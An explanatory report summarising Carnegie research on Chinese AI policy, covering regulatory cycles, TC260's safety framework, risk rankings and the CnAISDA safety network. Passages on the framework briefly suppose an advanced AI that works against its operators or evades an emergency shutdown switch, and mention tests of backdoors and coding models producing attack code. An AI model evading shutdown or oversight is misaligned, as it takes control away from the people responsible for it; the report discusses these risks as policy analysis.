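# How China Views AI Risks: The Carnegie Analysis by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan

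## What do Singer and Sheehan think drives Chinese AI policy?

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan study Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, where they co-direct the China AI Initiative. Their three main studies of 2025 deal with how Chinese officials, scientists and companies think about the dangers of advanced AI. All three address whether China takes these dangers seriously and whether that would change what it does. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, June 2025) describes the founding of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the government-backed AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, July 2025) offers a general explanation of why Chinese AI policy loosens and tightens. *How China Views AI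 Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, October 2025) examines Framework 2.0, non-binding safety guidance from a Chinese standards committee.

A year earlier, in August 2024, Sheehan (2024) argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that worry about catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm, for example from AI that escapes human control, had begun among a few elite scientists and was now reaching the party's policy circles. The best political evidence came from the Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting at which top party leaders set economic and social policy for about five years. A single clause from the meeting called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The clause appeared alongside food safety and biosecurity, and the plenum dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section, so Sheehan took it to concern large threats to the public. It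 was unclear which threats the leaders had in mind or what they meant to do about them. Sheehan also thought they were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States.

Statements like the plenum's are hard to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean protection from runaway systems, hackers, or chatbots that give forbidden answers about politics, and only the context shows which. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) questions Sheehan's reading of that context. It cites him as an example of a growing Western belief that Chinese views on safety are converging with Western ones, and warns that fundamental differences remain.

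The leadership of the Chinese Communist Party sets the general direction of AI policy, and ministries and agencies compete to turn it into rules. The strongest regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet, data and AI. Its original job was content control, which means managing what people can see and publish. TC260, a committee under the CAC, writes the technical standards companies follow to comply with the rules. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, focuses mainly on growth and has gained a coordinating role in AI.

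### The argument

Singer and Sheehan's July paper starts from a conflict between Party leaders' desire for AI to grow the economy and their desire to control companies, data and information. Strict rules increase control but slow growth somewhat, so the leaders must keep deciding how much growth to risk.

According to Singer and Sheehan, how tightly China's leaders control AI depends on how strong they believe the country's technology to be. Leaders who think China is behind regulate companies lightly and treat AI as a source of economic growth. Once they think it has caught up, they expect the industry to survive strict rules, and they reassert control. Leaders are also more willing to crack down when the economy is booming, because the risk seems greater in a slump.

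Singer and Sheehan argue that China's technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together until 2025, which made policy fairly predictable. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to the best American ones, while the economy stayed weak. They say this was the first time since 2017 that confidence gave the government a reason for more control while the economy gave it a reason for less.

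### Four eras

They support the argument with a history in four periods. The first, the "Go-Go Era", ran from 2017 to early 2020. It began with the New Generation AI Development Plan, in which the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The Ministry of Science and Technology was in charge, and the CAC had a marginal role. The economy grew by about 6.5% a year. Chinese start-ups' share of global equity investment in AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, when the American share was 38%, and provinces competed for companies with subsidies and research parks. Regulation was minimal. Singer and Sheehan attribute this partly to the newness of the technology, but mainly to a belief that a country still catching up could not risk early restraint.

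In the "Crackdown Era", from 2020 to late 2022, confidence replaced that belief. Chinese firms dominated the global facial recognition market, and many in the party thought China had matched or even passed the United States in key areas of AI. Economic growth dropped to 2.3% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and rebounded to 8.4% in 2021. Regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's stock-market listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi.

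The CAC now became the lead agency and produced China's first two binding rules aimed at AI. It issued the first, on recommendation algorithms, with three other agencies at the end of 2021. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) traces this rule to the party's alarm at news apps whose personalised feeds competed with the official agenda. Some of its provisions, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce. Others had practical effects. Users gained the right to switch recommendations off, and developers had to describe their algorithms and training data in a government registry and complete a security self-assessment. The second rule, on deep synthesis, covered deepfakes and other synthetic media. It required providers to label content that might mislead the public, register users under their real names and file with the same registry.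 The agencies finalised it in November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The release of ChatGPT began the "Catch-Up Era", which lasted until early 2025. It showed Chinese leaders that their companies had fallen behind, just after the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The economy had grown only 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and people had protested in the streets against the lockdowns. At first the CAC regulated as it had before. Its April 2023 draft rules for generative AI required developers to ensure that training data and outputs were "true and accurate", which no chatbot developer could guarantee. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version of July 2023 adopted many of their suggestions, and TC260 followed with standards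 that were still burdensome but gave companies a clearer way to comply.

The NDRC gained influence in the same period. It signed the 2023 rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies, and the order of signatures is one measure of rank in the Chinese bureaucracy. It also promoted a system for checking how new regulations would affect the economy. The government put off its plans for a comprehensive AI law. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan reflected this mood by using a phrase common in party circles, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," in the title of an analysis of the 2023 rules.

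DeepSeek's success opened the "Crossroads Era" in early 2025. Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of a return to control. Provincial officials reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors, some of its employees reportedly surrendered their passports, and in March regulators adopted a rule on labelling AI-generated content. Concern about frontier safety, the safety of the most capable models, also seemed to be rising, with a warning from Xi Jinping to the Politburo and the launch of CnAISDA. Financial pressures weighed against tighter control. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly 50% year on year in the first quarter of 2025, and state-owned companies and indebted local governments had taken the lead in using DeepSeek's models. Singer and Sheehan listed the era's key agencies as "TBD" (to be determined) and made no firm forecast, though they suggested that a better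 economy might leave the leaders freer to impose controls.

### How well the history fits

Singer and Sheehan use two variables to explain four cases, the last of which was unfinished when they wrote. With so few cases, such an explanation is easy to fit to them and hard to refute. The table sets out the cases as Singer and Sheehan describe them.

| Era | Leaders' view of China's AI | Economic growth | Policy |
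|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Behind | About 6.5% a year | Loose |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Tight |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Looser |
| Crossroads, from early 2025 | Close to level | Weak, with falling investment | Undecided in July 2025 |

Singer and Sheehan claim that China's economy and its leaders' confidence in Chinese AI moved in tandem until DeepSeek. The Go-Go Era doesn't fit this claim well, because in 2017 growth was strong but the leaders thought China was behind.

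The growth figures also fit the other eras poorly. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth was lower than the 3.1% that later counts as a reason for loosening. Controls then stayed fairly loose in 2023, although growth had recovered to 5.4%. Singer and Sheehan could reply that leaders may have seen the 2020 slump as a passing shock, and that the CAC issued its AI rules after the rebound. They could also argue that the 2023 figure overstates the health of an economy that was coming out of lockdowns, with a property crisis and record youth unemployment. These are fair replies, but they explain policy by how leaders feel about growth rather than by growth itself, and no statistic can count against that explanation.

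Technological confidence explains policy better than the economy does. In the three completed eras, policy was loose when leaders thought China was behind and tight when they thought it had caught up, a pattern that can be explained without the economy. The weak point is the evidence for these beliefs, which Singer and Sheehan infer largely from the industry's achievements, such as market share in facial recognition and the volume of research papers, and from how the government behaved. Using the government's behaviour as evidence of confidence makes the explanation partly circular, because confidence is supposed to explain that behaviour.

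Timing is another difficulty, as Sheehan's earlier research shows. The party turned against algorithmic news feeds in 2017 and identified deepfakes as a threat between 2017 and 2019, in the middle of the Go-Go Era. Officials and scholars then spent years on rules for both, and the deep synthesis rule took effect in January 2023, after the Catch-Up Era had begun. The date of a Chinese regulation may therefore reflect how long the bureaucracy took more than how confident the leaders felt that year.

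Singer and Sheehan suggest that, apart from the cycle, regulators relaxed after 2023 partly because they had learned that chatbots threatened content control less than they had feared. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Tiananmen does far less damage than a social media post that millions share.

### What has happened since July 2025

The government's first large step after the paper was to promote growth. In August 2025, the State Council published its plan for AI+, a campaign to spread AI throughout the economy, with a target of 90% adoption across large parts of it by 2030. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, predicted that the campaign would fall short. A similar campaign for the internet had worked in the 2010s because mobile payments and delivery apps were finished technologies that needed only capital to expand.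 AI needs months or years of adaptation before a hospital can use it, and investors were reluctant to fund this work. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups in the second quarter of 2025 was $4.7 billion, the lowest in a decade.

Controls grew alongside the campaign. The labelling rule and a national standard specifying the labels came into force on 1 September 2025. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes tighter enforcement over the year, with labelling as a main cause. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) names Jianying and Jimeng AI among the apps that the CAC penalised.

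The rules on companion chatbots are a better test, because the CAC drafted them after the paper appeared. The draft, published at the end of 2025, would require providers to look for signs of addiction in their users, hand the conversation to a human when someone clearly raised self-harm, and get each user's separate consent before training models on their conversations. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) called this a significant expansion beyond content control. Singer and Sheehan thought China's rapid catch-up had "likely emboldened regulators somewhat", though not enough to impose many new duties on companies, and they saw the consent requirement as a prime candidate for softening.

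In 2023, companies and scholars persuaded the CAC to drop its strictest demands, but on AI companions for minors, the CAC made its final rules stricter than the draft. The draft would have let children use companion services with a guardian's permission. According to a Guardian report carried by Slashdot, the rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 ban AI companions for minors altogether, and some large providers, including Doubao, removed the companion function entirely.

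The government has been gentler with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its May 2026 guidelines aim at orderly growth as much as at restraint, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents them as part of AI+. A summary by PolicyCN links them to a target of more than 70% uptake of agents and smart devices by 2027. In November 2026, a research institute under the industry ministry and companies including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent agreed to a voluntary pact. *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews, lists its eight measures, which include both security defences and faster deployment in industry.

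The comprehensive AI law is also back on the agenda. The Carnegie history treats its postponement as a mark of the Catch-Up Era, so its return looks like a swing towards control, although the officials promoting it in public come from the NDRC, the planning ministry. An NDRC spokesman promised in July 2026 to speed up work on the law, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that another NDRC official repeated the promise on 3 November. China still had no national AI law at that point. The NDRC has gained a say without displacing the CAC, which is listed ahead of it among the issuing bodies for both the agent guidelines and MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). MIIT, the industry ministry, comes first in the latter list.

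Singer and Sheehan's model partly predicted this. Confidence was high after DeepSeek, and binding rules and penalties did increase. But they had also tied further controls to an improving economy, and growth was 4.5% in the third quarter of 2026, below the rate of 2023. The NDRC had acknowledged continuing difficulties in July, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. A cycle also does not describe the period very well, because the government tightened controls and promoted AI at the same time. It was strict where AI products reach children or can deceive the public, and lenient where they might raise output.

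Some of the pressure on policy now comes from concerns that the 2025 model leaves out. Officials worry that AI companions will deepen loneliness and discourage marriage. Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of AI-driven unemployment has risen steeply over two years among ordinary people and apparently among senior officials, who have also begun to worry about the public's fear. Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the faster the AI+ campaign succeeds, the sooner graduates may find that the jobs they trained for are gone. Leaders with this concern could restrain AI because it works well enough to displace workers, whether or not they think China is ahead.

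Attention to catastrophic risk follows the cycle least closely. Chinese scientists and officials began to discuss such risk more openly after ChatGPT, and China joined the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, while regulators were loosening controls at home. The controls that tighten and loosen in the July paper mostly apply to content and companies. In their October article, Sheehan and Singer still named politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and judged that Beijing gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

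## Which AI risks does China's policy community recognise?

Framework 2.0, the subject of the October 2025 article, lists nearly thirty AI risks and measures to address them. TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released it on 15 September 2025. It is non-binding, but Sheehan and Singer treat it as useful evidence of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI's dangers, and as a possible preview of future standards and regulations.

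The CAC guided the project, and the emergency response centre organised the drafting. The acknowledgements list the technical bodies closest to the government, leading laboratories and universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. With so many participants, the framework is a fair record of what the policy community agrees is a risk. It is a weaker guide to priorities, because a group this large can settle many disagreements by adding another risk.

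### How the framework works

The drafters sort AI risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, for example when biased training data leads to discriminatory answers. Application risks come from its use, and include deepfake fraud and failures of critical infrastructure. Derivative risks are wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and heavy electricity use. The drafters pair specific risks with technical countermeasures. They also add policy tools, such as ethics reviews and shared risk databases, and more than thirty instructions for different stages of an AI system's life. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model.

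A grading system is meant to help regulators match their effort to the danger. It grades AI systems by their level of intelligence, type of application and scale of use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A film recommender with a few thousand users would presumably get a low grade, and a highly capable system that helps run a national power grid would get a high one. Because these factors describe a system and its use, they can't be used to rank one kind of risk, such as job losses, against another, such as weapons misuse. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". The drafters left each sector's regulators to adapt it.

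TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024. The table compares the three versions, using SESEC's summary for the first two and the contents pages of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) for the third.

| Version | Released | Groups of risks | Grading | Safety guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Inherent, application | Concept of grading AI systems | Organised by who is involved |
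| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Inherent, application, derivative | Five levels of risk | Organised by stage of the life cycle |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Inherent, application, derivative | Principles in an appendix | Organised by stage, with a separate appendix on AI agents |

### What changed in 2025

Sheehan and Singer see the main changes in version 2.0 in its treatment of open models, of jobs and society, and of catastrophic risk.

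Chinese companies release many open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and the government has generally supported them. Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of such models. The drafters worry that a flaw in a popular model will spread to the products others build on it, and that criminals will find it easier to train "malicious models". In response, they say only that assessment of how flaws spread "should be strengthened".

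Sheehan and Singer are right to find this unsatisfying, because it deals with inherited flaws but does nothing about criminals. A developer may hold back a dangerous model after an assessment, but nobody can recall the weights once they are public. A year later, China still lacked some of the necessary tests. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on version 3.0, that regular professional testing was urgently needed for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

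The wording on jobs became much blunter. Version 1.0 described AI as "accelerating the reconstruction of traditional industry modes" and changing traditional views on employment, while Version 2.0 predicts "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". The drafters also worry that people who rely on AI will lose the ability to learn and create independently, and that users will become emotionally dependent on humanlike systems.

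The passage on CBRN misuse warns that terrorists and extremists could gain weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while answering. One proposed countermeasure is to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of a model's training. This helps with open models, because a user who removes a model's refusals cannot easily extract knowledge it never learned. However, it does little about retrieval, the route the passage describes, because a model can look up documents it was not trained on.

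A new appendix on trustworthy AI lists loss of control first and calls for humans to "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. For extreme situations, it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control", meaning ways to halt a system quickly. These precautions are sensible for AI that runs on its operator's own computers, but they work only if the operator notices the problem in time and the system cannot evade the switch. They offer little protection with open-weight models, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people run elsewhere.

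The drafters were working with an unsettled concept, AI "loss of control". *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of it in Chinese writing. In ordinary Chinese, the term covers both a machine ceasing to work as intended and people losing the ability to manage it. An emergency switch is better suited to a malfunction than to a capable system that works against its operators.

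Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote an official explainer of Framework 2.0 and considered its coverage of extreme risk one of the most important updates. He wrote that the framework brought existential risks, including AI-designed weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI behaviour, "into policy considerations". Sheehan and Singer quote this as a sign of how influential scholars read the framework, but caution that such explainers are an imperfect guide to later regulation.

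These risks were not entirely new in 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists weapons knowledge, job displacement and AI beyond human control among the concerns of version 1.0. That list is not fully reliable, because it also includes the group of derivative risks, which SESEC dates to version 2.0. But Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0's treatment of catastrophic risk as "deeper", which is consistent with the topic already being in version 1.0. Version 2.0 added detail and countermeasures.

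The preface to Version 3.0 describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, and calls for vigilance about whether the technology will outrun human foresight and control. Version 3.0 also treats the risks of AI agents separately. In a state television interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng explained that this is because agents carry out tasks, so their mistakes can spill over from the virtual world into the physical one.

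### Who is the framework for?

How much the framework reveals about what Chinese officials believe depends largely on its intended audience. It may reveal little if the drafters wrote it mainly for foreigners, as part of China's AI diplomacy. If they wrote it for Chinese agencies and companies, it is more likely to reflect real concerns and lead to rules. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the audience is primarily domestic, and that abroad the framework lets China lead by example without preparing any specific international agreement.

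Singer and Sheehan first point out that the CAC released version 2.0 of its framework at China Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, only a week before the United Nations General Assembly met. At the UN meetings, China instead presented a vague initiative encouraging other countries to spread AI through their economies. Singer and Sheehan also argue that version 1.0 had already led to standards in China.

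TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* also appears to be aimed partly at foreign readers. Both versions came with an official English translation. The introduction to version 1.0 (2024) gives its purpose as implementing the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for international cooperation on AI, and the CAC again linked the framework to the initiative when it announced version 2.0. According to Geopolitechs, version 2.0 also calls for work on global rules through the UN, the G20, BRICS and other bodies. China Daily, a state newspaper for foreign readers, quoted an expert surnamed Hong who said the framework brought China closer to international norms and offered "a China solution to global AI governance".

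The venue may indicate which agency is responsible for the document more than whom it is for. The CAC runs Cybersecurity Week and oversees TC260, so the event is a natural place to publish the committee's work, whoever the readers are. At the UN, the foreign minister speaks for China, and Wang Yi announced a Chinese project on AI capacity-building there in September 2024, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reported.

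Better evidence of a domestic purpose came with version 3.0. Wen told companies that regulators could use the framework as a yardstick when supervising them, which gives companies a reason to read it even if diplomats also find it useful. Geopolitechs suggests another domestic motive. In its account, the CAC had grown cautious about new binding law after its generative AI rules and used the yearly updates to keep its influence.

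Sheehan and Singer are probably right about the main audience, but this does not show that Chinese leaders share every concern on the list. The framework records what experts and technical bodies put forward with the regulator's approval, and the leadership can still act on some parts and ignore others.

### From framework to standard to rule

How much the framework matters in practice depends on whether agencies turn it into requirements for companies. TC260 first maps out the standards it needs, then invites organisations to help write them. Regulators can build the finished standards into their rules. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and expect China to turn its guidance into binding requirements much faster.

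In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 published a draft plan called "AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)". *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, noted that technical standards plans from this period included frontier risks. Standards for labelling AI-generated content followed.

Sheehan and Singer use labelling as their main example of the framework's record, but it does not fit well. Sheehan later explained that the requirement first appeared in the 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms. Regulators barely enforced it at first, then refined it in further rules and standards until autumn 2025. Since the requirement was already law three years before version 1.0 of the framework, the framework can at most have helped develop it. The example does show how Chinese regulators develop technology rules, starting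 with a broad demand and making it more precise over several years.

Risk grading is a better test, because version 2.0 introduced the five levels. Ten days after its release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard, which SESEC calls "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application". No finished version appears to have come out by early December 2026, fourteen months later. That is not long for a national standard, but it is slow compared with the four months between version 1.0 and the standards plan. Framework 3.0 still sets out grading as principles in an appendix, though China National Radio's website reported that the new version put more emphasis on grading and on matching measures to risk.

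On 22 September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines on how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, they do not explicitly address frontier risks. Later that autumn, another standards group completed a national standard that includes guidance on assessing how generative AI affects employment. It was not mandatory when Sheehan described it in spring 2026. On this record, concerns about content have moved furthest towards enforceable rules. CBRN misuse and loss of control have official countermeasures, but it is much less clear that anyone must apply them.

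### Which risks come first?

In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Sheehan asked influential members of China's policy community to rank a list of risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. In 2024 they ranked AI's effect on jobs sixth out of seven. In 2026 they ranked it second, virtually tied with misinformation and far ahead of everything else. The list included catastrophic risk, so that must have been well behind.

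Sheehan calls these surveys "very unscientific". Each had about twelve participants, who inform government regulation and company policy. He warns of selection bias and says the answers may not reflect deeply held beliefs. Differences in who took part could also explain some of the change, because the groups were so small. Sheehan still takes the result on jobs seriously because it matches what he sees in policy documents, state media and public debate.

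He thinks officials worried less before because they had lived through repeated economic upheavals that left most people far better off. China's output per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, and officials probably expected AI to follow the same pattern.

Several influential policy experts separately told Sheehan that a dispute over robotaxis in Wuhan made officials take job losses, and public fear of them, seriously. In June 2024, a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. The argument grew online after one of Baidu's robotaxis hit a pedestrian. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by repeatedly hailing cars and cancelling, but he could find no record of this. The dispute came at a time when young people were struggling to find work and employers were cutting pay.

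The policy response was still limited in spring 2026. The AI+ plan had called for employment risk assessments, and in January the labour ministry promised measures on AI and jobs, but nothing concrete had followed two months later. The firmest step came from an arbitrator in Beijing, who ruled that a company could not dismiss someone just because AI could do the job. Xinhua defended the ruling, arguing that a company that chooses to adopt AI should bear the risk. Sheehan suspects that the authorities want to slow layoffs and buy time. He thinks generous welfare payments are unlikely because Xi Jinping has warned that they breed idleness.

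Loss of control ranks much lower in a November 2025 report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an influential think tank under the industry ministry. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT sets priorities by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gives loss of control "medium-low priority" because, although the harm would be very severe, CAICT considers it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely, even though the harm is smaller. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

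This is a reasonable way to allocate inspectors, but if safeguards against a catastrophe take years to develop, a government that waits until the danger is likely may start too late. CAICT's call for preparation partly answers this objection, but it has put more effort into testing models for security problems. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and rated two as high risk and nine as medium. In tests where people without expertise asked for malicious programs, 32.7% of attempts produced working attack code.

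The report does not discuss CBRN misuse, although CAICT's president had earlier stressed its importance. Days later, the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Its sections on nuclear and biological weapons do not mention AI risks. Concordia AI thinks the white paper may focus on chemicals simply because China wanted to highlight a workshop it had co-hosted on AI and chemical safety, since Chinese government bodies have raised the nuclear and biological risks elsewhere.

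Official attention to loss of control appears to have grown since then. An expert interviewed in May 2026 for ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but officials "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it". In September, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and AI's biological risks. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers still largely saw AI as powerful but governable.

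Framework 3.0 reflects the same outlook. It makes preventing loss of control one of its principles but calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). However, its warning about self-improving AI weakens CAICT's reason for ranking loss of control so low. If AI is already beginning to accelerate its own progress, the technology is more mature than CAICT assumed in 2025, and by CAICT's own method the risk should rank higher.

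## Who in China worries about catastrophic risk, and do they have influence?

The Carnegie studies describe four groups with different stakes in AI safety. Some senior scientists and former officials fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The party leadership mainly wants AI to raise growth. Regulators and standards experts write guidance such as Framework 2.0, though their binding rules have dealt mostly with content. AI companies want to build competitive models and stay on good terms with the state. Some people, such as professors who advise the cabinet, belong to more than one group. This grouping draws on several papers and is not a formal typology by Singer and Sheehan.

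In a June 2025 paper, Singer and colleagues study the scientists and former officials who worry about catastrophic risk, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They call the leading figures policy entrepreneurs, meaning people who work for years to get an idea adopted as policy. Interviews are a good way to learn about negotiations that left little public record, but people close to a new institution have reasons to talk up its importance.

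### Four people with access

Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. His undergraduate programme at Tsinghua University in Beijing supplies talent to some of the country's leading AI start-ups, and Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter. Yao told a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists issue joint warnings.

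Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, advises the State Council. He and Yao helped write a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, leads CISS, the Tsinghua security centre that studied the Chinese terms for loss of control. The centre has long held Track II dialogues (talks between non-governmental experts) with American think tanks.

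Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could lead to human extinction, and he sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. He also signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

Singer and colleagues explain that academics are one of the main ways policy ideas reach China's leaders. These four therefore have better access than outspoken scientists in many countries. But the leaders also hear from economists, ministries and companies that want AI to spread faster, and Singer and colleagues say the safety group is in the minority.

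### The road to Paris

In 2021, Xue chaired an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI, including a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Singer and colleagues see this as the first significant appearance of catastrophic risk in Chinese policy. The norms had little immediate effect because regulators were busy with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

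The scientists found a more receptive audience abroad. In May 2023, several Chinese academics and industry leaders signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit despite considerable controversy. China signed a declaration there that mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Some of China's leading AI thinkers now wanted a Chinese counterpart so they could work formally with the new institutes.

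Several Chinese panellists backed the idea publicly at a Beijing conference in June 2024. A month later, the party's Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight. Its official explainer mentioned risks to jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations", so the clause looks less like a response to catastrophic risk than Sheehan thought at the time. But a senior official from Jiangsu province, writing about the same clause in the *People's Daily*, called for research on "frontier safety technology".

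Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it. At the United Nations in September 2024, Zeng showed a slide with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA launched in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

It is a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose one over the others. Concordia AI lists eight founding members, including Tsinghua, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. CCID, another body under the industry ministry, is the most surprising member because it has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent the interests of industrial development to balance the safety experts.

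### What CnAISDA does and lacks

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international discussions of AI, including those with other countries' safety institutes. When Singer and colleagues described it in June 2025, it had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its website was only in English, and its address and phone number were at Tsinghua. The British institute began with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff, and it tests models for dangerous capabilities such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack.

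CnAISDA does no testing itself, but some of its members, including CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, have tested for risks ranging from answers that harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work sometimes unclear.

The association also presents itself a little differently to foreign and Chinese readers. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. The English text of its launch document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text calls for early warnings about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. The difference matters because a threshold would commit people to deciding in advance how much danger is too much.

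Singer and colleagues named the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test of CnAISDA's influence. They would look at how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. They assessed the results that October in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers. CnAISDA had hosted well-attended panels on topics such as technical verification and the risks of AI agents, and an NDRC official had publicly confirmed that the government backed it. The Shanghai laboratory, working with Concordia AI, had published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models.

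But CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget, and it had "so far taken little substantive action" on risks of global scale. Premier Li Qiang used the conference to back a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, which Singer and colleagues saw as part of a growing focus on spreading AI abroad. The laboratory's tests were probably the most useful result, and they did not require CnAISDA to have its own resources. The association appears to have received little press attention in 2026.

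### Are the leaders listening?

In April 2025, the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, held only its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues took this as a sign that the people behind CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership, and that regulation might follow.

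The session came two months after the Paris launch, but official concern was growing before then. Concordia AI reported that in January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior leaders, called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely but neglected threat. In February, the government added AI safety to the risks that officials must monitor under its national emergency plan. Three days later, at a Politburo session on public security, Xi grouped AI risks with natural disasters and unsafe food and drugs.

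Some of the concern seems to come from the security establishment. In December 2024, an official at a think tank with close ties to the national security authorities published an essay rejecting "development first, governance later" and recommending measures against CBRN misuse. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had called for a system to control AI risks to be created quickly. A year before Chen's call, his ministry had warned that "poisoned data" could "mislead public opinion". When security officials talk about AI risk, they may be thinking of political stability as much as catastrophe.

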